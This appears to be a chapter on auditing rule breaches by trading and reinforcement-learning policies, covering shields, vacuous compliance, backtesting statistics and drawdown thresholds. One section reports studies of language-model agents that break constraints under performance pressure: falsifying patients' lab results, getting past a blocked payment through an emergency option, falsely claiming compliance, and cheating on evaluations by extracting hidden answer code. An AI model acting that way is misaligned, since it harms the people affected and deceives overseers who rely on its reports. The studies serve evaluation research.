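The reward-penalty policies are a better candidate for exploitation, because their training did include the violations. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* attributes the breaches to strong equity returns in the test period, when holding too much in equities often paid more than complying. But the policies had stopped learning before the test period began, so they could have learned that trade-off only from earlier data, which the explanation does not cover. The 33.4% also comes from a single penalty weight of 0.1, and a heavier penalty might have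 produced fewer breaches.

The rule-following allocator uses no learning. It starts from equal shares and moves them inside the limits for the current market state. It never broke a rule, and its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to volatility, was 0.80, higher than that of any policy trained to respect the rules. A record of zero breaches therefore doesn't prove that a policy is skilled or that there is no better way to comply.

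### Depth, distance and timing

With a 50% limit on equities, a breach count treats a share of 50.1% the same as one of 90%. An auditor can distinguish them with little extra work by recording the depth of each breach, meaning the distance beyond the limit. A policy that holds 51% in equities on ten days has more breaches than one that holds 90% on two days, but its total depth is 10 percentage points, compared with 80.

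In the mandate study, the median breach of the rules on equity, bond and commodity shares was 4.6 percentage points under the proposed method and about 20 points for the learners without limits. The learners without limits also broke the concentration rule on 61–87% of days, while the policies trained under constraints never came within 0.10 of that cap.

The distance to the limit is also informative on days without a breach. The median distance from the nearest share limit was ten points for the proposed method's portfolios, seven for the reward penalty's, and one to three for those of the learners without limits. Part of the proposed method's distance comes from its training, which kept pushing the policy until it satisfied each rule with two points to spare.

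A short distance to a limit indicates that the limit deserves a closer look, but it is not evidence of exploitation by itself. If equities pay more than bonds and the cap on equities is 50%, the best permitted portfolio holds exactly 50%, and a sound policy will stay there all year. A policy that is adding equity risk through options, which the cap doesn't count, will also stay at 50%.

With a weight of 0.10, the policies breached more often in the first three days after a change to a Bull or Crisis market than on the days that followed. In Bull markets they breached on 22.3% of the early days and 7.5% of the later ones. In Crisis the rates were 25.6% and 12.4%. This fits the slow adjustment mentioned earlier, and the researchers attribute roughly a third of the Crisis breaches to delay in detecting the new state.

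That estimate may be too high. There were about 18 early Crisis days on average, and about a third of the Crisis breaches fell on them. If the policies had breached on those days at the later rate of 12.4%, roughly half of these breaches would still have happened, so the delay would explain only about a sixth of all Crisis breaches. The study treats the comparison as descriptive because the windows are so short.

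### Corrections made by a shield

A shield can prevent every breach without changing what the policy proposes. Suppose the imagined policy proposes 60% in equities on 100 of 250 days, and a shield cuts each of those proposals to 50%. The breach count is zero, even though the policy proposed a forbidden allocation on 40% of days. An auditor can see this only if the system logs each proposal as well as the executed action.

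*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own experiments, defines the intervention rate for such shields as the share of steps in which the safety function altered the action. The formula in Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, is equivalent to

intervention rate = probability that the proposed action is outside the safe set

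where the probability covers the states that the policy visits with the shield running. The last condition limits what the rate can prove. Without the shield, the policy's early mistakes would have taken it into different states, so its breach rate there could have been higher or lower than its intervention rate.

A high intervention rate does not prove a fault either. In the experiments in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which included a simulated quadrotor, a lower rate often came with a higher reward. But Stolz and colleagues tested a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and when they made it lighter or gave it more acceleration, the shield intervened more often while the vehicle reached the goal about as often as before or more often. A policy may learn to propose aggressive actions because the shield corrects them. Whether that is acceptable depends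 on whether the owner will ever run the policy without the shield.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports zero violations and few corrections for shielded robots, but notes that the number of corrections depends partly on how often the policy enters the region where the shield might have to act. A policy that rarely enters that region will have few corrections even if most of its proposals there are unsafe.

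The shield may also be wrong. Stolz and colleagues changed the vehicle's braking force and mass but left the old values in the shield. With weaker brakes or a heavier vehicle, the shield allowed actions that led to collisions. Updating the shield's values eliminated the collisions throughout the tested range. A log that records only whether the shield classified each action as safe would have missed the collisions that occurred with the old values, so the auditor should count breaches from an independent measurement, such as contact between the vehicle and an obstacle.

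### Rules that never had to bind

A policy can have no breaches of a rule because the situation the rule addresses never arose, which specialists in formal verification call vacuous satisfaction. If the portfolio's rulebook caps equities at 30% in a crisis and the audit year has no crisis, the rule never applied. The policy's breach rate for that rule is therefore undefined, but a report that divides by all 250 days will show 0%.

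*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. If the agent enters an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through the activation square and then the reset square, and the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy every rule and earn the same return, but only the first provides evidence that the agent resets when it has to.

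A run satisfies the specification vacuously if it would still do so if the reset were impossible, because the reset then played no part. Bacchiani defines a vacuity score as the share of satisfying runs that are vacuous. If 100 runs satisfy the specification and 30 of them needed the reset, the score is 0.7.

In a simulated taxi task, a maintenance warning obliged the driver to visit a maintenance location. Every learned policy avoided the warning, so none faced the obligation. An auditor should not credit these policies with following the maintenance rule, though they may be driving well, since avoiding the need for maintenance is often better than responding to it. Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force a rule's trigger to occur, which for the imagined portfolio means simulating a crisis.

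A rule can also apply every day without affecting the policy. In preliminary work for *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, the researchers used limits that overlapped across market states, and the trained policies held nearly the same portfolio in every state. One allocation satisfied all three sets of rules (Bull, Bear and Crisis), so the rules did not require the policy to respond to a crisis. The researchers call this the safe-harbor effect.

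They then tested it with four rulebooks, starting with the one in the table above and making the limits overlap more each time. The breach rate fell from 4.84% to 4.20%, then 0.33%, then zero. Meanwhile, the difference in equity share between market states shrank from 26 percentage points to 1. Looser limits explain some of the fall in breaches, because the Crisis rules permitted 6.4% of all possible allocations in the first rulebook and 44.0% in the last.

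The policy with no breaches had ignored the distinction that the rules were written around, and no compliance measure would have flagged this. If the owner wanted less risk in a crisis, the overlap made the rulebook itself an imperfect proxy for that goal.

An auditor can check for such an overlap before any policy runs. If the highest minimum for an asset class is above the lowest maximum, no single portfolio satisfies all the rules, as with the 40% minimum and 30% maximum for equities in the original mandate. The auditor can compare the policy's average holdings in each market state to see whether it responded to the state.

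### Violations by language-model agents

Such counts have also become a standard way to test language-model agents under pressure to perform. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent works with files and commands on a simulated computer. The agent's instructions include legal, ethical or safety constraints and a performance target. In one scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

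Each scenario has one version that demands the target and another that only makes it attractive. Four language models score every run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median score of 3 or more counts as a violation. Across 12 models, the violation rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In 50 pairs of runs, the model violated a constraint only when the instructions demanded the target, and in 30 pairs only when they did not. Models helping with a journal submission violated the constraints in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for a grant renewal, which was nearly the same task. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the benchmark includes, and Li and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of incidents in real use.

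The severity scores measure how serious the breaches are, and they can reverse a ranking based on violation rates. Llama 4 Maverick had a lower violation rate than GPT-5.5 (16.2% compared with 21.2%) but a higher average severity (1.68 compared with 0.71). Even if every Llama violation had scored 5, violations would have contributed only 0.81 to its average, so at least 0.87 came from runs below the threshold, where the scale covers negligence and mistakes that the agent corrected. No human checked the scores, but in 96.5% of cases at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the run crossed the threshold.

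Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) counted violations in *Unfinished-Bench* with a program instead of a model judge. The program reads the tool logs and the server's final state, and records a violation if a protected item changed, such as a payment that still lacked a signature. The benchmark has 97 scenarios in seven fictional organisations, and the agent can fully complete each task only by breaking a rule. They ran 12 open models with and without "persistence", meaning instructions to keep going and up to six automatic reminders when the agent stops early.

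| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Few of the document violations happened because the agent did not know the rule. With persistence, 98.3% of them came after the agent had displayed the rule, and in 87 of 98 runs that a language model examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before acting. These breaches are closer to exploitation than those of a buy-and-hold fund, because the agent could not complete the task without them. But the agents were instructed to complete the task, and the experiment does not show that training had rewarded the models for breaking rules to do so.

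A third version of each scenario removes the rule and permits the action, to test whether the model would act at all. Without this control, a breach count would favor inactive models. In this version, gpt-oss-20b acted least often and frequently used no work tools, so Lee and colleagues attribute some of its apparent compliance to failure to do the task.

The benchmark's count also misses attempts that the tools blocked. In one run, an agent tried to sign for a payment under another person's name and stopped when the tool refused. After the second reminder, it released the payment through an emergency option. If the run had ended when the agent first stopped, it would have counted as compliant despite the blocked attempt.

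The agents' reports were less reliable than the logs. In 12 of 20 sampled runs in which Gemma 4 26B broke a rule, it claimed in its final report that it had complied.

### How breaching runs affect a score

An evaluator who finds breaches must decide how to count those runs in the performance score. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks within the rules and 20 by breaking them, and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if the breaches count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% if the evaluator discards those runs.

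The choice had a much larger effect when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

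| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the cheating runs as failures may understate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. All three also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and it cautions that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

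## What a small count or a zero count can prove

A breach count is the number of days on which a policy broke the limit during the audit. An auditor usually also wants the underlying breach rate, the share of days on which the policy would break the limit over a very long run. One year of data gives only a rough estimate of that rate, especially when the count is small.

### A year without breaches

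Suppose the policy has the same probability p of a breach every day, and one day's result is unrelated to the next. The probability of no breaches in n days is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the auditor can solve for the value of p at which its probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the answer is roughly 3/n. For 250 days the exact figure is 1.19%.

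The 1.19% figure is a 95% upper confidence bound. A policy with a higher breach rate would have less than a 5% chance of having no breaches in the year. This does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1.19%, because that probability also depends on how plausible the different rates were before the audit.

| Length of clean record | Upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 21 days (one policy under monthly retraining) | 13.3% |
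| 250 days | 1.19% |
| 299 days | 1.00% |
| 2,500 days | 0.12% |
| 7,488 days (about 30 years) | 0.04% |

Even a year with a clean record is therefore too short to show, at this level of confidence, that the imagined portfolio policy meets its 1% loss limit. The last row shows the rate at which the policy that sells crash insurance suffers its 40% loss. The equity cap requires a rate of exactly zero, which no clean record can prove, however long it is. That proof would have to come from the system's design, such as code that trims every oversized order.

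Dependence between days weakens the bound. If market conditions last ten days at a time, and the policy breaches on either all ten or none, a year contains 25 independent observations instead of 250, and the bound rises from 1.19% to 11.3%. In the earlier example of a policy that misbehaves on 50 days in one year out of twenty, the whole year is a single observation. With n = 1 the formula gives a bound of 95%, so a clean year provides almost no evidence about how common bad years are.

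Counting smaller units doesn't help either. If the policy keeps roughly the same holdings all day, that day's decisions mostly repeat one observation, so the 0.015% bound calculated from the 19,500 decisions a year in the earlier example would be too low.

The investment-mandate study had 97 Crisis days. If those days were independent, zero breaches would imply a Crisis breach rate of at most about 3%. However, about 18 of the days fell within three days of a change to Crisis, which suggests about six separate episodes. If a policy behaves similarly throughout an episode, the upper bound is closer to 39%.

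### A few breaches of a 1% loss limit

The imagined policy may exceed its daily loss limit on 1% of days, so some breaches are expected. If days are independent, the probability of exactly x breaches in a year follows the binomial formula:

P(x) = C(250, x) × 0.01ˣ × 0.99^(250−x)

Here C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. A compliant policy averages 2.5 breaches a year, but it has none in 8.1% of years and five or more in 10.8%. A policy that breaches at three times the permitted rate still has four or fewer breaches in 12.8% of years.

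Bank supervisors also have to judge models from small counts. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how they should check the risk models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Each day the model forecasts the bank's value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts the breaches over about 250 trading days. Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

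The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the binomial probabilities behind these zones (the yellow zone is now officially called amber). The table below shows the total probabilities for each zone and the volatility that would produce each rate if the imagined policy's returns were normally distributed with mean zero.

| True breach rate | Annual volatility | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
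|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 11.3% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.4% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A policy that raised its volatility from 10% to 11.3% would stay in the green zone in almost half of all years. No single cut-off solves this, because lowering it flags more compliant policies and raising it misses more risky ones. The Committee acknowledged this limit, so it chose three zones. A green result requires no response, an amber result calls for more information, and a red result almost certainly indicates a problem.

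Amber starts at five breaches because a compliant model has five or fewer in 95.88% of years. The false alarm rate is 10.8% rather than about 4%, because the 95.88% includes years with exactly five breaches, which are already amber.

The current version of the rule, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, took effect in January 2023 and keeps the same boundaries. The bank's capital multiplier rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five breaches and 2.00 at ten. The bank must count breaches once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if the previous day's positions had stayed unchanged, and the higher count applies. A day with a missing loss figure or forecast also counts as a breach, and any auditor could adopt that rule to prevent missing data from improving the record.

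Individual trading desks face a looser test. A desk loses permission to use its own model if it has more than 12 breaches of the 1% forecast or more than 30 of a 2.5% forecast in a year. By the Committee's probabilities, a desk with a true breach rate of 5% on the 1% forecast would have 12 or fewer breaches in about half of all years.

All these probabilities assume independent days. Suppose a policy's breach rate is 0.5% in nine years out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth, when markets are turbulent. Its long-run average is 1%, and it lands outside the green zone about as often as the binomial formula predicts, but it reaches the red zone in about 9% of years, compared with about 0.025% if the rate were always 1%. A red result is therefore strong evidence that the rate was above 1% that year, but much weaker evidence that the long-run average is above 1%.

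### Testing the rate and the timing

The zones apply to one limit and one sample size. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave a more general test, which compares how well two breach rates explain the count: the permitted rate and the observed one. For a 1% limit and x breaches in 250 days, with the observed rate written as q = x/250, the statistic is

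LR = 2 × [ln(qˣ(1 − q)^(250−x)) − ln(0.01ˣ × 0.99^(250−x))]

The statistic is zero when the observed and permitted breach rates are equal, and it grows as they move apart. In large samples, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time for a compliant policy. Five breaches give 1.96, six give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the auditor would reject the permitted rate at seven breaches.

The test also rejects a count of zero, for which the statistic is 5.03. A compliant policy has no breaches in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test's false alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. Lopez found the same 9.5% by simulation in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*. An auditor looking only for excessive risk could ignore zero counts and reject at six or more breaches. That rule has a false alarm rate of 4.1%, but it misses a policy with a 3% breach rate in 23.7% of years.

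However, an auditor who ignores zeros could miss the policy that sells crash insurance. That policy has no breaches in about 90% of years, so a count of zero is about eleven times as likely for it as for a policy that really exceeds its limit on 1% of days. A very cautious policy would also have no breaches, so the auditor can't tell the two apart from the count alone, but a zero is still a reason to inspect the holdings.

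A test of the rate ignores when the breaches happened. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, treats the correct rate and independence as separate properties. Christoffersen's test, as Lopez sets it out, examines independence by comparing the chance of a breach after a clean day with the chance of a breach after another breach. Let T₀₁ be the number of times a breach follows a clean day, T₁₁ the number of times a breach follows a breach, and T₀₀ and T₁₀ the numbers of times a clean day follows each. The two chances are then

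π₀₁ = T₀₁ / (T₀₀ + T₀₁) and π₁₁ = T₁₁ / (T₁₀ + T₁₁)

The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model with these two chances and a model with the same chance every day. The 5% critical value is again 3.84 in large samples.

With five breaches in the middle of a 250-day year, the results are as follows.

| Pattern of the five breaches | Independence statistic |
|---|---|
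| Spread across the year | 0.2 |
| One pair on consecutive days, the rest apart | 3.2 |
| All on consecutive days | 31.0 |
| Every second day within nine days | 0.2 |

The five breaches in the last row fall within nine days and are obviously clustered, but the test compares each day only with the day before, so it gives the same result as if they were spread over the year. Other versions use longer lags. Adding Kupiec's statistic to this test's statistic gives a joint test of breach rate and timing, with a critical value of 5.99.

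Clustering shows that the binomial probabilities are unreliable for that log. It doesn't prove exploitation, because turbulent markets and slow adjustment can also cause clustering.

Lopez also found in simulations that both tests often accept inaccurate risk forecasts. He proposed scoring each breach by the square of its excess loss, so that larger breaches count more.

### Checking the count every day

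The false alarm rates above apply to an auditor who looks once, on a date fixed in advance. If the years are independent, a compliant policy has about a 43% chance of at least one amber or red result in five annual audits. The Basel Committee asked for a count every quarter, based on the latest twelve months. That schedule adds more counts to the five annual ones, so the chance is higher.

Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first bad result makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an auditor runs a one-sided 5% test every evening of whether the breach rate exceeds 1%, and raises an alarm at the first failure. One breach in the first five days would trigger the alarm, as would two in the first 35 or three in the first 82. A policy with a true breach rate of 1% would set off a false alarm in about 15% of 250-day years, compared with 4.1% for a single test on day 250. If the auditor kept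 testing forever, a false alarm would be certain.

One way to avoid this is to run the test as a bet against the claim that the policy complies. Start with a capital of 1. After each day with a breach, multiply it by 3, and after each clean day, multiply it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the breach rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

At a lower rate the average is below 1, so the auditor can't expect to make money from a compliant policy, whatever stopping rule the auditor uses. If the auditor stops as soon as the capital reaches 20, the expected final capital is still at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditor checks every day and never fixes an end date. This is a case of Ville's inequality, and statisticians call the running capital an e-process.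 *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) explains the general theory and applies it to tests of financial risk forecasts.

Three breaches in the first 17 days would bring the capital to 20. Eight by day 250 would also be enough, compared with six for the single test. For a policy with a true rate of 3%, the capital usually takes about a year to reach 20, so being able to stop at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. Different multipliers would detect other rates faster.

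The bet requires the chance of a breach to be at most 1% every day, given everything that happened before, but it doesn't require the days to be independent. The policy with a 5.5% rate in turbulent years fails this condition even though its long-run average is 1%. So the owner has to specify before the audit whether the 1% limit is an average over many years or applies in every market.

The same method can account for the size of losses. Oestmann and Dickhaus give an example for variance, in which the auditor divides the squared distance of each day's return from its expected value by the claimed variance. If the claim is true, this ratio averages 1. If the imagined policy's expected return is close to zero, a loss of 1.9%, or three standard deviations, gives a ratio of 9. On a quiet day the ratio is almost zero, so the auditor should bet only part of the capital each day.

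Most of the work on this method concerns expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which banking rules now use to set capital requirements. Tests of expected shortfall usually also need a value-at-risk forecast. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) removes this requirement, but its version for dependent returns assumes a particular model of how risk changes over time.

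An operator can pass some of these tests by overstating the risk. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) treats this as an advantage in banking, because a bank that reports more risk must hold more capital. The advantage disappears if a trading system sets its own loss limit and faces no penalty for setting it high, so someone else should set the limit.

### Failures too rare to sample

Rare failure rates are hard to estimate mainly because they require so many trials. If each of N independent trials has a breach probability p, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a fraction of the true rate, is √((1 − p)/(pN)). For a 1% rate and 250 days, this is 63%. An auditor would need about 250,000 days, or a thousand years of trading, to estimate the crash rate of 0.04% to within 10%.

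Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that the rarity of breaches also affects training. They trained simulated agents whose total cost was allowed to exceed a limit in at most 2% of runs. A standard method that learned from a yes-or-no breach signal settled at breach rates of 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% in three environments. In their analysis, the signal becomes noisier relative to its size as breaches become rarer.

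Estimating the rate of rare failures from the mean and standard deviation of ordinary results can give a figure that is far too low. In one of these environments, a walking robot had a limit on battery use that was typically 6.1 standard deviations above its average use. A normal distribution would put the breach rate at about one in a billion, but the actual rate was about 0.2%, roughly two million times higher.

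Cantelli's inequality gives a safer estimate because it holds for any distribution. The probability of being at least z standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + z²), which is 2.6% for z = 6.1. But the auditor must know the true mean and standard deviation. In a year without a crash, the policy that sells crash insurance earns 0.05% every day, so the standard deviation in its log is zero, and an auditor who used that figure would wrongly rule out a crash.

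With a simulator, an auditor can search for failures instead of waiting for them. Suppose crashes occur on 0.04% of real days, but the auditor generates them on 10% of simulated days. A run of 1,000 days then contains about 100 crashes instead of 0.4. Crash days are 250 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so the auditor gives each one a weight of 1/250. If the policy breaches its limit on 40 of the crash days, these breaches add 40/250/1,000, or 0.016%, to the estimated daily breach rate.

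Without the weights, the same log would show 40 breaches in 1,000 days, but that 4% rate doesn't apply to ordinary trading. The weights also depend on the assumed probability of a crash, and nobody knows the true probability precisely for real markets. A single failure proves that the failure can happen, however unlikely it is, but a search that finds none proves much less because it may have varied the wrong conditions. The StoreBench study also searched the code for exploits, which can reveal ones that no agent happened to try.

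### When auditing takes exponentially many queries

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove a limit on what any such search can achieve. Their auditor must work out which of many equally good policies is running. The auditor can choose a state and learn exactly what the policy would do there, but cannot look inside the policy.

In their main example, a system starts at a single point and moves at random into one of M branches. Every action earns the same reward, so all policies are optimal. Policy number i behaves unusually on branch i and like all the others everywhere else. A query on the wrong branch rules out only one candidate. After n queries, the auditor has found the right branch with probability n/M and otherwise has to guess among the remaining M − n candidates. The total chance of success is at most

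n/M + ((M − n)/M) × (1/(M − n)) = (n + 1)/M

With 1,024 branches, reaching a 90% chance of success takes 921 queries. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of branches, M. It is exponential only in the number of bits needed to name a policy, which is 10 for 1,024 candidates.

The result requires many near-optimal policies that differ noticeably in how often they take particular actions in particular states. The differences must also be hidden, so that any one query can expose only a few candidates. Having many good policies isn't enough. For example, an 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest paths between opposite corners, but an auditor can identify the one a policy takes with 14 queries by asking for its next move at each step.

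An auditor who sees only sampled actions may need many samples just to detect that an unusual state exists. Suppose a policy chooses a certain action 50% of the time in every state except one, where it does so 52% of the time. With 64 candidate states, Shihab and colleagues put the required number of samples on the order of 160,000.

This doesn't make ordinary limits exponentially hard to audit, because checking them doesn't require identifying the policy. To check an equity cap, the auditor only needs to compare each day's holdings with 50%. A complete log shows every breach that occurred, however many other policies could have earned the same return. The chance of a future breach is also no harder to bound than before. If the unusual action in the 1,024-branch example were a breach, it would occur in one run out of 1,024, and about 3,070 ordinary runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it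 at least once.

The result matters more when someone can choose the conditions. A trader who knows which market pattern triggers an unusual order can create that pattern, so a breach that occurs once in 1,024 random runs could occur every time. To rule this out, an auditor needs to narrow down the possible triggers, for example by reading the code, because the lower bound applies only to auditors who query the policy from outside.

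## Watching drawdown against a threshold

A policy can lose a little every day, never exceed its daily loss limit and still ruin the portfolio. Drawdown adds the losses up. If Xₜ is the cumulative result on day t and Mₜ is its highest value so far, then

drawdown on day t = Mₜ − Xₜ

The maximum drawdown is the largest of these values over the period.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
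| Portfolio value | 100 | 104 | 101 | 107 | 99 | 103 | 110 | 106 |
| Highest value so far | 100 | 104 | 104 | 107 | 107 | 107 | 110 | 110 |
| Drawdown | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The maximum drawdown here is 8, which is 7.5% of the peak of 107. The current drawdown is 4, or 3.6% of 110.

The hypothetical portfolio policy has a drawdown threshold of 10%. Its portfolio value is also the running total of its proxy objective, so the drawdown check can reveal a true loss only if that loss eventually appears in the returns. The formulas below add daily returns instead of compounding them, which makes little difference for drawdowns of around 10%.

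### Drawdowns from chance alone

Suppose a policy has no edge and no fault, so its cumulative result is a random walk with no drift. At a peak, a gain leaves the drawdown at zero and a loss raises it. Away from the peak, the drawdown is equally likely to rise or fall. The walk's distance from its starting point behaves the same way. By a theorem of Lévy, which *Results on the Supremum of Fractional Brownian Motion* (2009) applies to financial risk, the maximum drawdown has the same distribution as the walk's largest distance from its start in either direction.

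The average follows from a formula in *Drawdowns of diffusions* (2024). Let θ be the time a walk with a volatility of 1 takes to reach a drawdown of 1. For any α > 0, the average of e^(−αθ) is 1/cosh(√(2α)). A drawdown of size d takes d² times as long, because a random walk spreads with the square root of time. The maximum drawdown in one year thus exceeds d exactly as often as 1/√θ does, and the two have the same average. Since

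1/√θ = (1/√π) ∫₀^∞ α^(−1/2) e^(−αθ) dα

averaging both sides and substituting u = √(2α) gives

E[1/√θ] = √(2/π) ∫₀^∞ du/cosh u = √(2/π) × π/2 = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25

The expected maximum drawdown over T years with volatility σ is √(π/2)·σ·√T. With 10% volatility, that is about 12.5% in one year, which is already above the threshold.

The probability of staying within a threshold d for the whole period is close to

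(4/π) × e^(−π²σ²T/(8d²))

as long as d is not much larger than σ√T. For a 10% threshold, 10% volatility and one year, this gives 1.273 × 0.291, or 37%. A policy with no edge and no fault therefore crosses the threshold in about 63% of years. The figure assumes continuous monitoring. An auditor who sees only closing values misses some peaks and troughs within the day, which lowers it to about 56%. Over two years, the continuous figure rises to 89%. To bring it down to 5% in one year, the owner would have to set the threshold at about 22.4%.

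### Thresholds by Sharpe ratio

Most owners expect their policy to make money, and upward drift makes drawdowns shallower. The size of this effect depends on the Sharpe ratio. *Two centuries of trend following* (Lempérière, Deremble and colleagues, 2014) defines this ratio as the average return divided by the volatility, both annualised. A policy that earns 0.04% a day makes 10% a year, so its Sharpe ratio is 1 if its annYearly volatility is 10%.

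For normally distributed returns with 10% volatility, the probability of crossing the 10% threshold within a year is as follows.

| True Sharpe ratio | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| −1 | 87% |
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 13% |

An alarm is only about twice as likely for a policy with no edge as for one that earns 10% a year, so it is weak evidence against a claimed Sharpe ratio of 1. It is stronger evidence against a claimed ratio of 2. Suppose a policy earned a Sharpe ratio of 2 in a simulator that filled orders at out-of-date prices, but has no edge in the real market. Its drawdown would cross the threshold in 63% of years, compared with 13% if the simulated result were real. Drawdown is most useful for detecting loopholes like this one, which make money in the simulator but not in live trading.

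Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculated how bad a drawdown has to be before a manager should doubt the assumed Sharpe ratio. With Sharpe ratio S, the drawdown in progress at the end of a ten-year period has a 5% chance of being deeper than about 1.50/S times the annual volatility, and a 5% chance of having lasted longer than about 2.14/S² years. For the imagined policy, with S = 1 and 10% annual volatility, these limits are 15% and just over two years. If the policy were 20% below its peak, which is twice its annual volatility, the highest Sharpe ratio consistent with that drawdown at the 5% level would be 1.50/2 = 0.75.

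Rej and colleagues give three possible explanations for a drawdown beyond these limits. The manager may have been unlucky, the assumed Sharpe ratio may have been too high, or the random-walk model may underestimate drawdowns. The test cannot separate bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio. It also cannot identify exploitation specifically, because exploitation can fall under either of the last two explanations. A simulator bug would lead to an overestimated Sharpe ratio, and a hidden risk of crashes would make the random-walk model wrong.

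Long drawdowns are also normal for sound strategies. Lempérière and colleagues tested trend following, which buys what has risen and sells what has fallen, on two centuries of prices. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.7, a typical drawdown lasts about two years, and four years is not exceptional. The strategy had been roughly flat since 2011, which led some investors to suspect that too many funds were using it, but it had done much worse in the 1940s. A version that followed three-day trends seemed to have stopped working by 2003. A few flat years would look much the same whether a strategy had stopped working or was in a normal drawdown, so the long record was needed to distinguish the two.

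The limits from Rej and colleagues apply to the drawdown on a single date. An auditor who watches continuously will see the deepest drawdown of the whole period, which needs a higher threshold. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) estimates the deepest drawdown by simulating daily returns. The table converts the results to 10% volatility. In each cell, the first figure is the median and the second is the level that one simulated path in ten exceeds.

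| Sharpe ratio | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0% / 15.7% | 12.3% / 21.1% | 14.5% / 24.5% | 17.8% / 29.6% |
| 1.0 | 7.7% / 13.2% | 10.1% / 16.8% | 11.6% / 18.9% | 13.7% / 21.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% / 11.3% | 8.6% / 13.9% | 9.7% / 15.1% | 11.2% / 17.0% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% / 9.7% | 7.5% / 11.5% | 8.4% / 12.6% | 9.6% / 14.0% |

With a Sharpe ratio of 1, the policy is more likely than not to breach its 10% threshold within two years.

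An auditor who builds such a table should let the average return vary between simulated paths. An earlier version of Landolfi's simulation rescaled every path to have exactly the intended average return. This removed the paths that ended low, which contain the deepest drawdowns, so the thresholds were too strict.

### Corrections for real returns

Landolfi then kept the Sharpe ratio and volatility fixed and changed the shape of the returns. Short-volatility strategies, which collect steady gains by betting against large market moves, had a slightly lower median drawdown over three years than the normal benchmark (10.5% compared with 11.6%, at a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 10% volatility), but their one-in-ten drawdown was higher (24.8% compared with 18.8%). Trend-following strategies had drawdowns close to the benchmark's in depth but took longer to recover.

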